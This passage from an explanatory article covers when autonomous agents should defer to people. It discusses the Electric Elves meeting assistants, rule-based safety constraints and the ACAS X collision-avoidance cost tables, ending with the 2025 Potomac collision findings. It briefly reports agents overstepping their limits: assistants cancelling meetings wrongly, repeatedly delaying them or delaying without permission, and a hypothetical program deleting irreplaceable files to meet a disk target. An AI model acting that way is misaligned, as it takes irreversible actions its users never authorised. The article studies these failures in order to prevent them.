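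- Decision quality: the expected value of a decision by the user or by the agent, including the cost of possible mistakes.
- Response probability: how likely the user is to answer by a given time.
- Waiting cost: what the team loses while nobody has decided.
- The price of changing the schedule, and how much time the change buys.

For "ask the user, then act alone at time *T*", the formula is

$$EU = \int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_U - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_A - W(T)]\int_T^\infty p(t)\,dt$$

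where $Q_U$ and $Q_A$ are the quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, $W(t)$ is the total cost of waiting until time *t*, and $p(t)$ is the probability density of an answer at time *t*. The first integral covers the cases in which the user answers in time. The second is the probability that the user doesn't, in which case the team gets the agent's decision and has paid for the whole wait. (Scerri and colleagues also let decision quality change over time.)

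Suppose a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −20. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a decision quality of 8 − 4 = 4, while a user who is always right has 10. Waiting *t* minutes subtracts 0.05*t*², so five minutes subtracts 1.25 and twenty minutes subtracts 20. These figures are illustrative, but the reply times come from the office, where users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and an hour on a Palm handheld. As in Scerri and colleagues' calculations, a user who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any earlier one.

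With a five-minute time-out, a user at a workstation answers in time with probability 0.632. These cases contribute 6.32, minus 0.20 for waiting. In the remaining cases, the agent decides after five minutes, which contributes 0.368 × (4 − 1.25) = 1.01. The total is 7.13. The same calculation for other strategies gives:

| Strategy | User at a workstation | User on a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone at once | 4.00 | 4.00 |
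| Ask, then act alone after 5 minutes | 7.13 | 3.30 |
| Ask, then act alone at the best time | 7.73 (after 12 minutes) | 4.05 (after 1 minute) |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 7.50 | −350 |

The five-minute time-out is too short for the workstation and too long for the handheld, where the agent would do better not to ask at all. The agent should wait as long as the expected gain from another minute exceeds the loss from the added delay. A user's decision is worth 6 more than the agent's, and at a workstation the chance of an answer is about 0.2 per minute, so the expected gain is 1.2 per minute. The loss from delay reaches 1.2 per minute after 12 minutes, and the agent should then take over. If the loss per minute never rose, an agent that was right to ask would always be right to keep waiting. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their general model.

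Delaying the meeting lets the agent wait a few more minutes for a reply without losing utility for the wait. In the example, a 15-minute delay at the scheduled start adds 0.10 to the best strategy's expected utility when the average reply takes one minute, 2.16 when it takes five minutes, and 1.32 when it takes an hour. The agent should delay when this gain exceeds the utility lost by rescheduling. Scerri and colleagues also find in their own model that the gain is largest at intermediate reply times, because a user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

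They also prove that no fixed number of delays is best in every setting. When they generated random settings with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy contained more than one hand-over in 70% of cases. If the penalty for waiting grew very slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there.

Some of their numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the waiting cost grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more believable than the size of the gaps between their scores. For a small meeting with the user at a workstation, acting alone scores 14.8, asking and then acting scores 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scores −277. For a large meeting with the user out of the department, waiting indefinitely scores about −2 × 10¹⁷, which can't be a realistic estimate of the harm from an unattended meeting.

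### What the agents counted as a cost

To run these strategies, the designers built a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting. The states recorded such things as the time, the user's location and any reply. The reward was a weighted sum with four main terms:

- a cost for moving the meeting from its original time, which depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due;
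- a cost for keeping the others waiting, based on how late the user was likely to be;
- a value for the meeting taking place, and a further value if the user attended;
- a cost for contacting the user, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a box on a computer screen.

The general version also includes a value for getting an answer from someone other than the agent. The first two terms separate this model from earlier assistants that considered only one user and one agent. They account for teamwork by subtracting the harm Friday's decision does to the rest of the group from that decision's expected utility.

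The first term makes the penalty infinite from the fourth rescheduling onwards, so no benefit elsewhere in the sum can justify it. This effectively limits the number of delays and rules out a repeat of the 50 delays, whatever the other weights are. Scerri and colleagues give another reason for the improvement, which is that one long delay has a higher expected utility than a string of short ones. That may well be true, but the absence of further 50-delay episodes isn't evidence for it, because the limit would have prevented them anyway. The protection against wrongful cancellations did depend on the weighing, since a large penalty for a mistaken cancellation made it better for Friday to ask first.

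Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting behaviour. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. It keeps waiting at the scheduled start. If the user still hasn't appeared five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

The model assumes that any answer from the user is correct. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) drops this kind of assumption and treats it as a central difficulty that people and agents may see a situation differently and so make inconsistent decisions. The model also has each Friday plan by itself. If another attendee's agent is about to delay the meeting, Friday might do better not to interrupt its own user, and a user who gets several questions at once will probably answer each more slowly. Scerri and colleagues left both problems for later work. Friday's utility covered the whole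 team, but its model included little about what the other agents would do.

### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel or similar reasons. The agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own.

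The group also chose its speakers by auction. Each user's Friday agent reported whether the user was capable of giving a talk and willing to do so, and an auctioneer agent decided when to stop waiting for bids. The agents settled five of seven auctions, and a person settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. In one auction, the agents closed the bidding after receiving only four of nine bids. In another, the winning bid listed the user as willing but not capable, which Scerri and colleagues count as a sign of flexibility.

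The full model was unnecessary for the auctions. The penalty for waiting and the pattern of bids were much the same each time, so one strategy was enough. The designers replaced the Markov decision process with three lines of code for "wait for bids, then decide" and replayed three auctions from the logs. The full model had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. The short program would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left. In a four-day auction, the largest difference would be about six hours.

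According to Scerri and colleagues, the new agents never repeated any of the four failures, and their remaining mistakes were mostly ones such as asking a user a few minutes too early. The group sent very few emails about late meetings and often ordered lunch through the agents.

This account comes from the system's three designers, who all used it themselves. Two of them had experienced the original failures, so they knew well what had gone wrong but also had a personal interest in the fix succeeding. No comparison group used the old version over the same months, and there is no count of how many meetings the old version handled before it failed. Even if the new version handled all 700 meetings without a serious error, its true rate could plausibly be one serious error in about 230 meetings. Users had also adapted to the system. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agents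 decided they were late and delayed the meeting, which would have made the agents look more accurate.

The report is better evidence about mechanisms. The four failures show that a fixed time-out can force an agent to make decisions it should leave to a person, and one real case is enough to establish that. The logs show that people let agents act alone many times and kept using them. They don't show how much of the improvement came from expected utility, since a simpler repair might have worked as well. Banning agents from cancelling meetings without permission and limiting them to three delays would have ruled out three of the four failures.

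Scerri and colleagues also cite as support that the Markov decision process followed the strategies their simpler formula had predicted. The match is close only if one ignores the two delays with which the process began in four of the six cases they compare. Both models also come from the same designers and share many assumptions, so their agreement is little evidence that those assumptions fit the users. A more independent comparison uses an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, who had measured how teams of remotely controlled robots performed as their operator gave them less attention. The formula reproduced the general shape of those results, though with values that Scerri and colleagues chose to represent each control system.

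The reward left out some costs. Users felt they had less privacy when a web page continually posted their location, and they worried about the credit card numbers used for ordering lunch. Better estimates of when users would reply could not have fixed this, because the reward had no term for privacy. A retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), also titled *Electric Elves*, lists privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of problems with AI systems, files that article under personal assistants that failed to maintain social norms.

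### When delaying is very cheap or very costly

The designers also varied the weights to see when Friday would give up control. As the penalty for moving a meeting rose, Friday at first asked more often, as expected, since a mistaken delay would do more damage. Beyond a certain point, it asked less often.

When delaying a meeting would do almost no harm, Friday may as well decide without asking the user. When a delay would be very disruptive, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't move the meeting, so it again has little reason to ask, and it more often tells the others that the user isn't coming. The user's answer is most useful between these extremes, where Friday could easily be wrong about whether to delay.

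A higher penalty for waiting had the same effect, but for a more worrying reason. When the others' time was very valuable, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because it couldn't risk a slow reply. Raising a penalty to make an agent more careful may therefore make it consult people less.

Changing the weight of the penalty for moving a meeting had a fairly small effect. The number of states in which Friday would ask the user stayed between 48 and 68 out of 2,800. These counts don't measure how often a user would have received a question, because Friday would have been in some states far more often than others.

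The weights in use lay in ranges where small changes made little difference to the agents' behaviour, which is reassuring because nobody could have known the right values exactly. Behaviour was less stable outside those ranges, and Scerri and colleagues warn that an application with different settings could be sensitive to small errors. Changing the value of holding the meeting without the user had a much larger effect than changing the other weights.

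### Rules that users could set

Users often knew things that the designers didn't. Someone might be sure of always answering messages in the office, for example, but have no idea how to express this as a response probability. The system therefore let users set rules of four kinds, which Pynadath and Tambe had developed in earlier work:

- A forbidden state is one the agent must never reach. Some users forbade any state with a meeting at noon, so that Friday couldn't move a meeting into their lunch break.
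- A forbidden action is one the agent must not take in a given state. Some users forbade everything except asking in certain situations, which forced Friday to hand over the decision.
- A required state is one the agent must eventually reach.
- A required action is one the agent must eventually take in a given state.

A rule can affect decisions long before the moment it describes. Suppose a user may have to board a plane before a meeting. The user's rules forbid Friday, at the start of the meeting, to move it, speak for the user or leave the others waiting. Friday can't reach the user on the plane, so it has no permitted action left, and that state becomes forbidden. Ten minutes earlier, waiting is therefore forbidden because the user might board in the meantime, and asking is forbidden because the user might board without replying. Friday has to make the decision itself immediately. If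 the rules don't allow that either, the earlier state also becomes forbidden, and so do any actions that might lead to it.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the chance that the user will board. A 1% chance leads to the same bans as a 40% chance, because a forbidden state must have probability zero. The program needs to know only which states can follow each action. An error in an estimated probability can still make Friday choose poorly among the permitted actions, but it can't lead Friday into a forbidden state unless the model gives a possible outcome zero probability. If the safety limit instead allowed a 1% risk, the program would need the actual probabilities to tell whether a plan met it.

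The drawback is that remote possibilities count as much as likely ones. If the model gives almost every outcome some chance of happening, the bans can spread back to the starting state and leave Friday with no acceptable plan. The program can at least detect this in advance and tell the user that the rules conflict.

To combine the rules with expected utility, the program gives each state three values: whether it is forbidden, which requirements the agent is sure to meet from there, and the expected utility. It compares actions on these values in strict order of priority. Actions often tie on the first value because, unlike an estimated risk, it has only two possible results, so many choices still depend on expected utility. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting plan has zero probability of breaking a ban exactly when the program marks its starting state as safe.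 The proof works backwards from the states that break a ban directly to those one step away, then two, and so on.

Requirements are harder to guarantee than bans. If Friday must get an answer and can keep asking, it may be certain to get one eventually, but no fixed number of attempts ensures this. The program counts such a requirement as unmet. If a requirement conflicts with a ban, the ban takes precedence.

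The designers tested the effect by combining ten rules from all the users. The rules removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one model and reduced the average number of actions available in the remaining states from 3.29 to 2.48. Because the program had fewer possibilities to consider, planning time fell by 28%, and by 53% in a larger model. Even with all ten rules, more than any single user had supplied, the agents still had many choices and needed expected utility to decide among them.

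### Weld and Etzioni's First Law

The idea of putting such rules above an agent's ordinary goals goes back to Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). The title comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which a robot's first duty is not to harm people and obedience comes second. In one of their examples, a program told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni called for credible ways to prevent such harm before anyone released autonomous agents, and Pynadath and Tambe later presented their constraints as a response.

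Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule covers safety. It names a condition that the agent must not make false at any step, such as every file on the disk having a backup on tape, and it overrides human orders. A "restore" rule covers tidiness, such as recompressing files at the end if they started out compressed. The agent can break a "restore" rule if it can't carry out its orders otherwise.

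Before adding an action to a plan, the program checks whether any of its effects would break a "dont-disturb" rule. Deleting paper.tex would break the backup rule if the file had no copy on tape. The program can then look for another way to free up space or add a step that copies the file first. If an action does damage only under certain conditions, the program can also plan to make sure those conditions don't hold. If none of these options works, the program should refuse the order.

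A "dont-disturb" rule restricts only the changes that the agent makes. If a file has no backup when the agent starts work, the agent doesn't have to create one. Any set of these rules is therefore consistent, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Forbidden states in Electric Elves are stricter. If someone else has already scheduled a meeting for noon, a user's ban on noon meetings is broken before Friday does anything.

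Weld and Etzioni considered utility functions but rejected them, mainly because of the computation they would need. An agent may have to examine every plan to find the best one, but it can stop at the first acceptable plan if it only needs to achieve its goal without breaking a rule. They acknowledged that their rules could express less than utility functions. An agent has to use some resources to do anything useful, and a rule against disturbing them can't specify how much use is too much. They asked whether agents could handle such trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory.

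Their method also assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its starting situation, that nobody else changed anything, and that every action had a predictable result. Few offices meet these conditions. Pynadath and Tambe's rules relax the last assumption by allowing an action to have several possible results, including changes in what the user is doing, but they still need a complete list of those results. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives formal safety guarantees for agents that learn by trial and error, including during learning. It defines safety in terms of the probability of avoiding unsafe states, and its guarantees apply when the part of the model that governs safety is known.

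## Aircraft collision avoidance and the cost of unnecessary alerts

Designers of cockpit warning systems face much the same problem as Friday's designers, with far more at stake. Too few alerts may lead to collisions, but too many disrupt traffic and may make pilots stop trusting the system. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is required on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide, uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), assigns a cost to each unwanted event and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, so its objective is a weighted sum.

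Both systems give pilots two kinds of message. A traffic advisory warns them that another aircraft may be a threat, but they aren't supposed to manoeuvre because of it alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or keep within a range of vertical speeds, and pilots train to obey it immediately. In tests of the two systems, an "alert" means a resolution advisory.

TCAS projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). If they will soon pass close to each other, it calculates the separation that a standard climb and a standard descent would each give. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough. Many other rules allow for sensor errors and slow pilot responses. The rules affect one another, so they are hard to change.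 The latest version contained only a few changes but took nearly six years, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, proposed that engineers build models of aircraft and pilots, agree on the costs, and let a computer find the best instructions. They noted the drawback that engineers may not be able to read the result directly. Regulators would then have to trust the method that produced it.

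### Computing the best action in advance

ACAS X uses a Markov decision process. In the version that Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe, five numbers define the state of an encounter with another aircraft, which engineers call the intruder:

- the intruder's height relative to the pilot's own aircraft;
- the own aircraft's vertical speed;
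- the intruder's vertical speed;
- the seconds left until a potential near collision;
- the current instruction and the state of the pilot's response to it.

A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Dividing each of the five numbers into steps gives about 15 million states. The candidate behaviours are to give no instruction or to give one of ten vertical instructions, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".

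The motion model treats each aircraft's vertical path as a sequence of accelerations and assigns probabilities to the possible next states. It also has to account for how pilots respond, because an instruction has no effect until they follow it. The standard assumption is that pilots respond to a first instruction after five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of *g*, and to later ones after three seconds, accelerating at a third of *g*.

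ACAS X's model allows a range of delays with those averages. Kochenderfer and colleagues show why the range matters with a simplified version that assumes pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. That version gives no instruction in the last five seconds before a collision, because it assumes none could take effect in time. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, so a late instruction could still prevent the collision.

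The computer works backwards from the moment of potential collision. With no time left, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are in a near collision and 0 if they aren't. For each state one second earlier, the program takes every available action, averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the action itself. It records the results and moves back another second. In symbols,

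$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

where $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* steps to go, $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action *a* in that state, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. In 2012 the whole computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

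The aircraft carries the finished table. Once a second, the system estimates the current state, looks up the expected cost of each action and chooses the one with the lowest. TCAS uses a single best estimate of the state, but ACAS X averages over a weighted set of possible states. It also averages over the time left, which is uncertain because either aircraft may turn.

### The price of an alert

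Asmar and Kochenderfer publish the costs that they used. The main ones are:

| Event | Cost | Number of events that cost as much as one near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Reversal, such as from "climb" to "descend" | 0.008 | 125 |
| Strengthening an instruction | 0.009 | 111 |
| Weakening an instruction | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Ordering a manoeuvre when the aircraft are over 500 feet apart in height | 0.01 | 100 |
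| Ordering a manoeuvre when they are over 1,000 feet apart in height | 0.03 | 33 |

If the system had only one chance to alert, and no other costs applied, it should do so whenever an alert would cut the probability of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. But it can usually wait and look again. Suppose two aircraft are 30 seconds apart, with a 2% chance of a near collision if nobody acts, and an alert now would reduce that to 0.01%. In ten seconds' time, there is a 90% chance that the danger will have passed. Otherwise the chance of a near collision will be 20%, and an alert at that point would reduce it to 1%. (The probabilities are illustrative.) The best choice then depends on the cost of an alert:

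| Cost of an alert | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.00105 | Alert now |
| 0.0025 (published value) | 0.0026 | 0.00125 | Wait, then alert if the danger remains |
| 0.25 | 0.2501 | 0.02 | Never alert |

Waiting instead of alerting now avoids nine alerts in ten, but it raises the chance of a near collision from 0.01% to 0.1%. If a near collision is assigned a cost of 1, waiting has the higher expected utility when each alert has a cost above 0.001.

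The real table also favours waiting in some situations. When two level aircraft approach head-on, ACAS X alerts about five seconds later than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that waiting can be best when the aircraft are at almost the same height, because a few more seconds may show which will be higher. TCAS does not wait in this way, and the delay surprised the engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

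Asmar and Kochenderfer chose the costs after several rounds of tuning, by looking at how the system behaved. The costs are therefore closer to tuning parameters than to a considered moral judgement that 400 alerts are as bad as one near collision, but they still determine how much risk the system accepts to avoid an alert.

Some costs depend on what happened earlier in the encounter. Including them in the table would make it too large, so the system adds them in flight. Several are infinite and so work as bans, like Friday's penalty for a fourth rescheduling. For example, ACAS X can't give an instruction in the first three seconds after it starts tracking an aircraft, because its estimates need time to settle.

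### When both aircraft have a system

Two aircraft on a collision course can avoid each other if one climbs and the other descends. Either arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, but the aircraft have to settle on the same one. If each makes a sensible choice by itself, both may climb.

ACAS X coordinates aircraft the way TCAS did. An aircraft that decides to climb sends the other a "do not climb" message, and the other must choose a compatible instruction. If both choose the same direction at once, the one with the lower identification number has priority and the other must reverse. Asmar and Kochenderfer add this coordination during flight by assigning infinite costs to incompatible instructions. The table itself assumes that the intruder has no collision avoidance system. Earlier researchers tried modelling both aircraft's choices together, but simpler schemes did better.

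To test the method, Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated 500,000 encounters twice, giving priority to a different aircraft each time. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it:

| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 4.92% |
| ACAS X with the basic method | 1.07% |
| The same, but the priority aircraft must also respect an instruction that the other issued first | 0.59% |
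| ACAS X with all its coordination rules | 0.33% |
| TCAS | 0.88% |

Without coordination, ACAS X was more than five times as risky as TCAS, even though its table had been optimised. Coordination rules cut its risk by a factor of 15 without increasing the share of encounters with an alert, which was 28%, compared with 53% for TCAS. Per million encounters, there would be about 2,900 near collisions without any system, 26 with TCAS and 10 with coordinated ACAS X.

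One of the rules corrects an error in the model. The table assumes that the intruder has no collision avoidance system, so ACAS X may not predict that the other aircraft will start following its own instruction. In one simulated encounter, the priority aircraft mispredicted the other's manoeuvre and reversed twice, and the two passed with 35 feet of vertical separation. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore banned the priority aircraft from reversing for ten seconds after a conflicting message if the two are within 200 feet vertically. With the ban, the aircraft passed 385 feet apart.

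If only one aircraft has a collision avoidance system, it cannot coordinate with the other and must do all the avoiding, and the table's assumption about the intruder is correct. This is common because small private aircraft usually don't carry one. A mixed pair of one TCAS and one ACAS X aircraft can still coordinate because both systems use the same messages. Such pairs had risk ratios of 0.29% to 0.37%, but the alert rate stayed at TCAS's level because either system could trigger an alert.

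### Three aircraft at once

A full model of several intruders would need at least three more state variables for each one. On the existing grid, a single extra intruder would multiply the number of states by about 32,000. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each intruder as if it were the only one, then combines them. Asmar and Kochenderfer illustrate two ways to do this with made-up costs:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
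|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for the first intruder | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for the second intruder | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Higher of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours a climb, while considering only the higher cost favours a descent. This resembles the choice between the sum and the worst-off rule for combining the payoffs of a group's members. Addition is flawed here because it counts the cost of an alert once for each intruder, although the pilots hear only one alert. With two intruders, the doubled cost delays the alert, even though an aircraft between two others may need more time than usual.

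The flaw matters less in the final design, which ignores any intruder that wouldn't justify an alert by itself. With that change, the two methods had almost the same risk. But neither can alert earlier than the single-intruder table would, even when the pilots need more time to get above or below both aircraft.

ACAS X can also order an aircraft to level off when one intruder is above it and another is below. This works well if the intruders have collision avoidance systems that will move them away, but it can send the aircraft into an unequipped intruder that won't move away. Banning level-offs within 150 feet of an unequipped intruder's altitude cut the risk by 44% in one set of encounters.

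The simulations with three aircraft gave the following results, with the higher-cost method for ACAS X:

| Aircraft with a system | Risk ratio, ACAS X | Risk ratio, TCAS | Encounters with an alert, ACAS X | Encounters with an alert, TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.4% | 13.0% | 46.0% | 64.2% |
| Two | 10.6% | 11.7% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Three | 7.2% | 8.4% | 64.5% | 80.2% |

The first row counts only near collisions that involve the equipped aircraft, so its risk ratios aren't comparable with those in the other rows. ACAS X was safer than TCAS in each row, but by 9% to 20%, compared with 63% for two equipped aircraft and no third. With two equipped aircraft and one unequipped, it also caused more near collisions that wouldn't have happened without any system (311 per million encounters, against 217 for TCAS). Many of these happened because instructions steered an aircraft away from the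 other equipped one and towards the unequipped one.

### Tuning for pilots and controllers

Limiting disruptive alerts was harder than reducing collision risk when tuning ACAS X. Holland and colleagues went through nine versions in fifteen months, all with a substantially lower collision risk than TCAS. But the first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more orders to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most.

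The team responded by raising the penalty for a reversal and making the penalty for any second reversal infinite. It also raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grew with the difference between the ordered and current vertical speeds. This encouraged milder instructions, such as telling pilots to level off when they were about to do so anyway.

In simulations with the final version, the risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Risk ratios depend heavily on the mix of encounters, so these figures aren't comparable with Asmar and Kochenderfer's. Disruptive climbs and descents fell by 28%, and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude fell by 53%. The paper gives two figures for the fall in total alerts (50% and 59%) and two for the fall in reversals (65% and 68%). Strengthened instructions rose by 6%, because ACAS X starts with the mildest instruction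 that looks safe and sometimes has to follow it with a firmer one.

More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the US monitoring data came during normal operations. About half came from encounters in which aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically and the pilots keep clear by sight. ACAS X gave 67% fewer alerts in these encounters. Frequent alerts about safe, routine traffic give pilots a reason to take the next alert less seriously, so fewer alerts may also improve safety. The simulations don't measure this effect because the simulated pilots respond in the same way however many false alarms they have had.

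### Where the probabilities come from

Near collisions are so rare that radar recordings contain too few to estimate the risk directly. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where ACAS X began, therefore built a statistical model of encounters from nine months of US radar data and used it to generate millions of artificial encounters. They also had a European model for further checks.

The alert rates come mainly from another source, a collection of more than 100,000 real encounters in 21 busy areas around airports. Each encounter was recorded because TCAS had alerted. The recordings are therefore better for finding alerts that ACAS X avoids than alerts that only ACAS X would give, so they probably overstate ACAS X's advantage. But ACAS X also alerted 47% less often than TCAS in Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations, which used the encounter model, so most of the improvement seems real.

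The model behind an early version of ACAS X left out a common situation, in which aircraft land on closely spaced parallel runways and fly near each other on purpose. As a result, ACAS X gave about 2,800 more alerts than TCAS during these approaches, an increase of 38%. The developers responded with a separate variant that had its own table for parallel approaches.

Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested what happens when pilots don't behave as the table assumes. They kept the table and the motion model the same and changed the simulated pilots in one aircraft at a time. Some pilots took two seconds longer than usual to respond, and others ignored their instructions.

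| Pilots' behaviour | TCAS | ACAS X | ACAS X without the ten-second ban on reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal in both aircraft | 0.88% | 0.33% | 0.59% |
| Slow in the priority aircraft | 1.25% | 0.74% | 1.28% |
| Slow in the other aircraft | 1.15% | 0.80% | 1.35% |
| No response in the priority aircraft | 7.43% | 3.80% | 3.92% |
| No response in the other aircraft | 5.14% | 2.89% | 2.49% |

ACAS X had a lower risk than TCAS in every row, but it was more sensitive to slow pilot responses. Two extra seconds of delay more than doubled its risk ratio and raised TCAS's by 31% to 42%. This is a common weakness of optimised systems, which perform best when conditions match the model. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest that a logic table computed with longer delays might be more robust.

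The full version did best in every scenario except the one in the last row, although Kochenderfer and colleagues write that it did best in all of them. If the pilots in the other aircraft ignore their instructions, the priority aircraft may need to reverse, and the ban can stop it from doing so in time. A failure to reverse contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. One crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend although TCAS had told them to climb, while the other crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that a reversal telling the second crew to climb would have prevented the collision.

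### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet was about to land, and the aircraft collided at a height of about 278 feet.

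The airliner's TCAS worked as designed. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend. Wagner (2026), who led the investigation's work on the airliner's systems, explains in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS gives no such instructions below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Its designers set these limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts.

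ACAS X kept the limits. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, every instruction has an infinite cost from when an aircraft descends below 900 feet until it climbs back above 1,100 feet. An alert with a cost of 0.0025 can be worthwhile even if a near collision is unlikely, but one with an infinite cost is never worthwhile, even if a collision is certain. The limit therefore gives avoiding low-altitude alerts strict priority over avoiding collisions.

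Some restriction near the ground makes sense, because an order to descend could be dangerous there and aircraft around an airport often fly towards each other before turning away as planned. But a high finite cost could also prevent most unwanted alerts. If a low-altitude alert cost 0.25, a hundred times the published value, ACAS X would give one only when it would cut the chance of a near collision by more than 25 percentage points. The 2013 design already adds a finite cost of 0.005 to one instruction, "do not climb", below about 1,100 feet. However, a finite cost works well only if the estimated probability of a collision is accurate, and the trouble with parallel approaches suggests that this estimate can be poor near airports.

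### Limits, equipment and airspace

The NTSB simulated the accident with different equipment and limits, which helps to separate their effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Airliner has ACAS X with the existing limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
| Airliner has ACAS X, with the limit for instructions lowered to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 90% |
| Helicopter has a version of ACAS X for rotorcraft, and the airliner keeps TCAS with its existing limits | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 50% |

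With the existing limits, ACAS X would have given the airline crew no instruction either. Switching to ACAS X alone would therefore have given them eight more seconds to look for a dark helicopter against the city lights. Most of the 90% reduction must come from the lower limit. The NTSB tested that limit only with ACAS X, so the simulations don't show whether TCAS would have done as well with it.

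Separately, the helicopter had no built-in traffic warning system, and the rotorcraft version of ACAS X was still in development. The crew's tablets could have warned them of the airliner 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots didn't usually watch the tablets on these low-level routes, and their helmets couldn't receive the tablets' audio.

The airliner had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives the satellite-based positions other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a system that used ADS-B In could have given the airline crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter's ADS-B Out wasn't working because of wrong settings, but repairing it alone would not have given the airline crew any more information, because the airliner couldn't receive the broadcasts.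 The benefit depends on both aircraft having the right equipment.

The NTSB listed the limits of both aircraft's warning systems only as a contributing factor. It said the probable cause included the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and its failure to review the route and act on warnings. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height.

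This order of blame fits the role of collision avoidance, which is a last resort after other protections fail. A working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an earlier near miss, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, but the FAA did neither. In March 2025 it removed the relevant section from its charts. That change removes the conflict between the route and the runway without improving the aircraft's equipment, whereas a lower alert limit could help at other airports too.

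### The recommendations so far

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and the rotorcraft version on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready. It also recommended requiring ADS-B In on every aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out.

The NTSB was more cautious about the altitude limits. It asked the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS X could feasibly use lower limits for both traffic advisories and instructions, and to require them if the evaluation found them safe. It did not recommend the 300-foot limit from its simulation. This caution seems right, because a simulation of one accident can show what an alert would have prevented but not how many unnecessary alerts the same limit would cause during ordinary landings.

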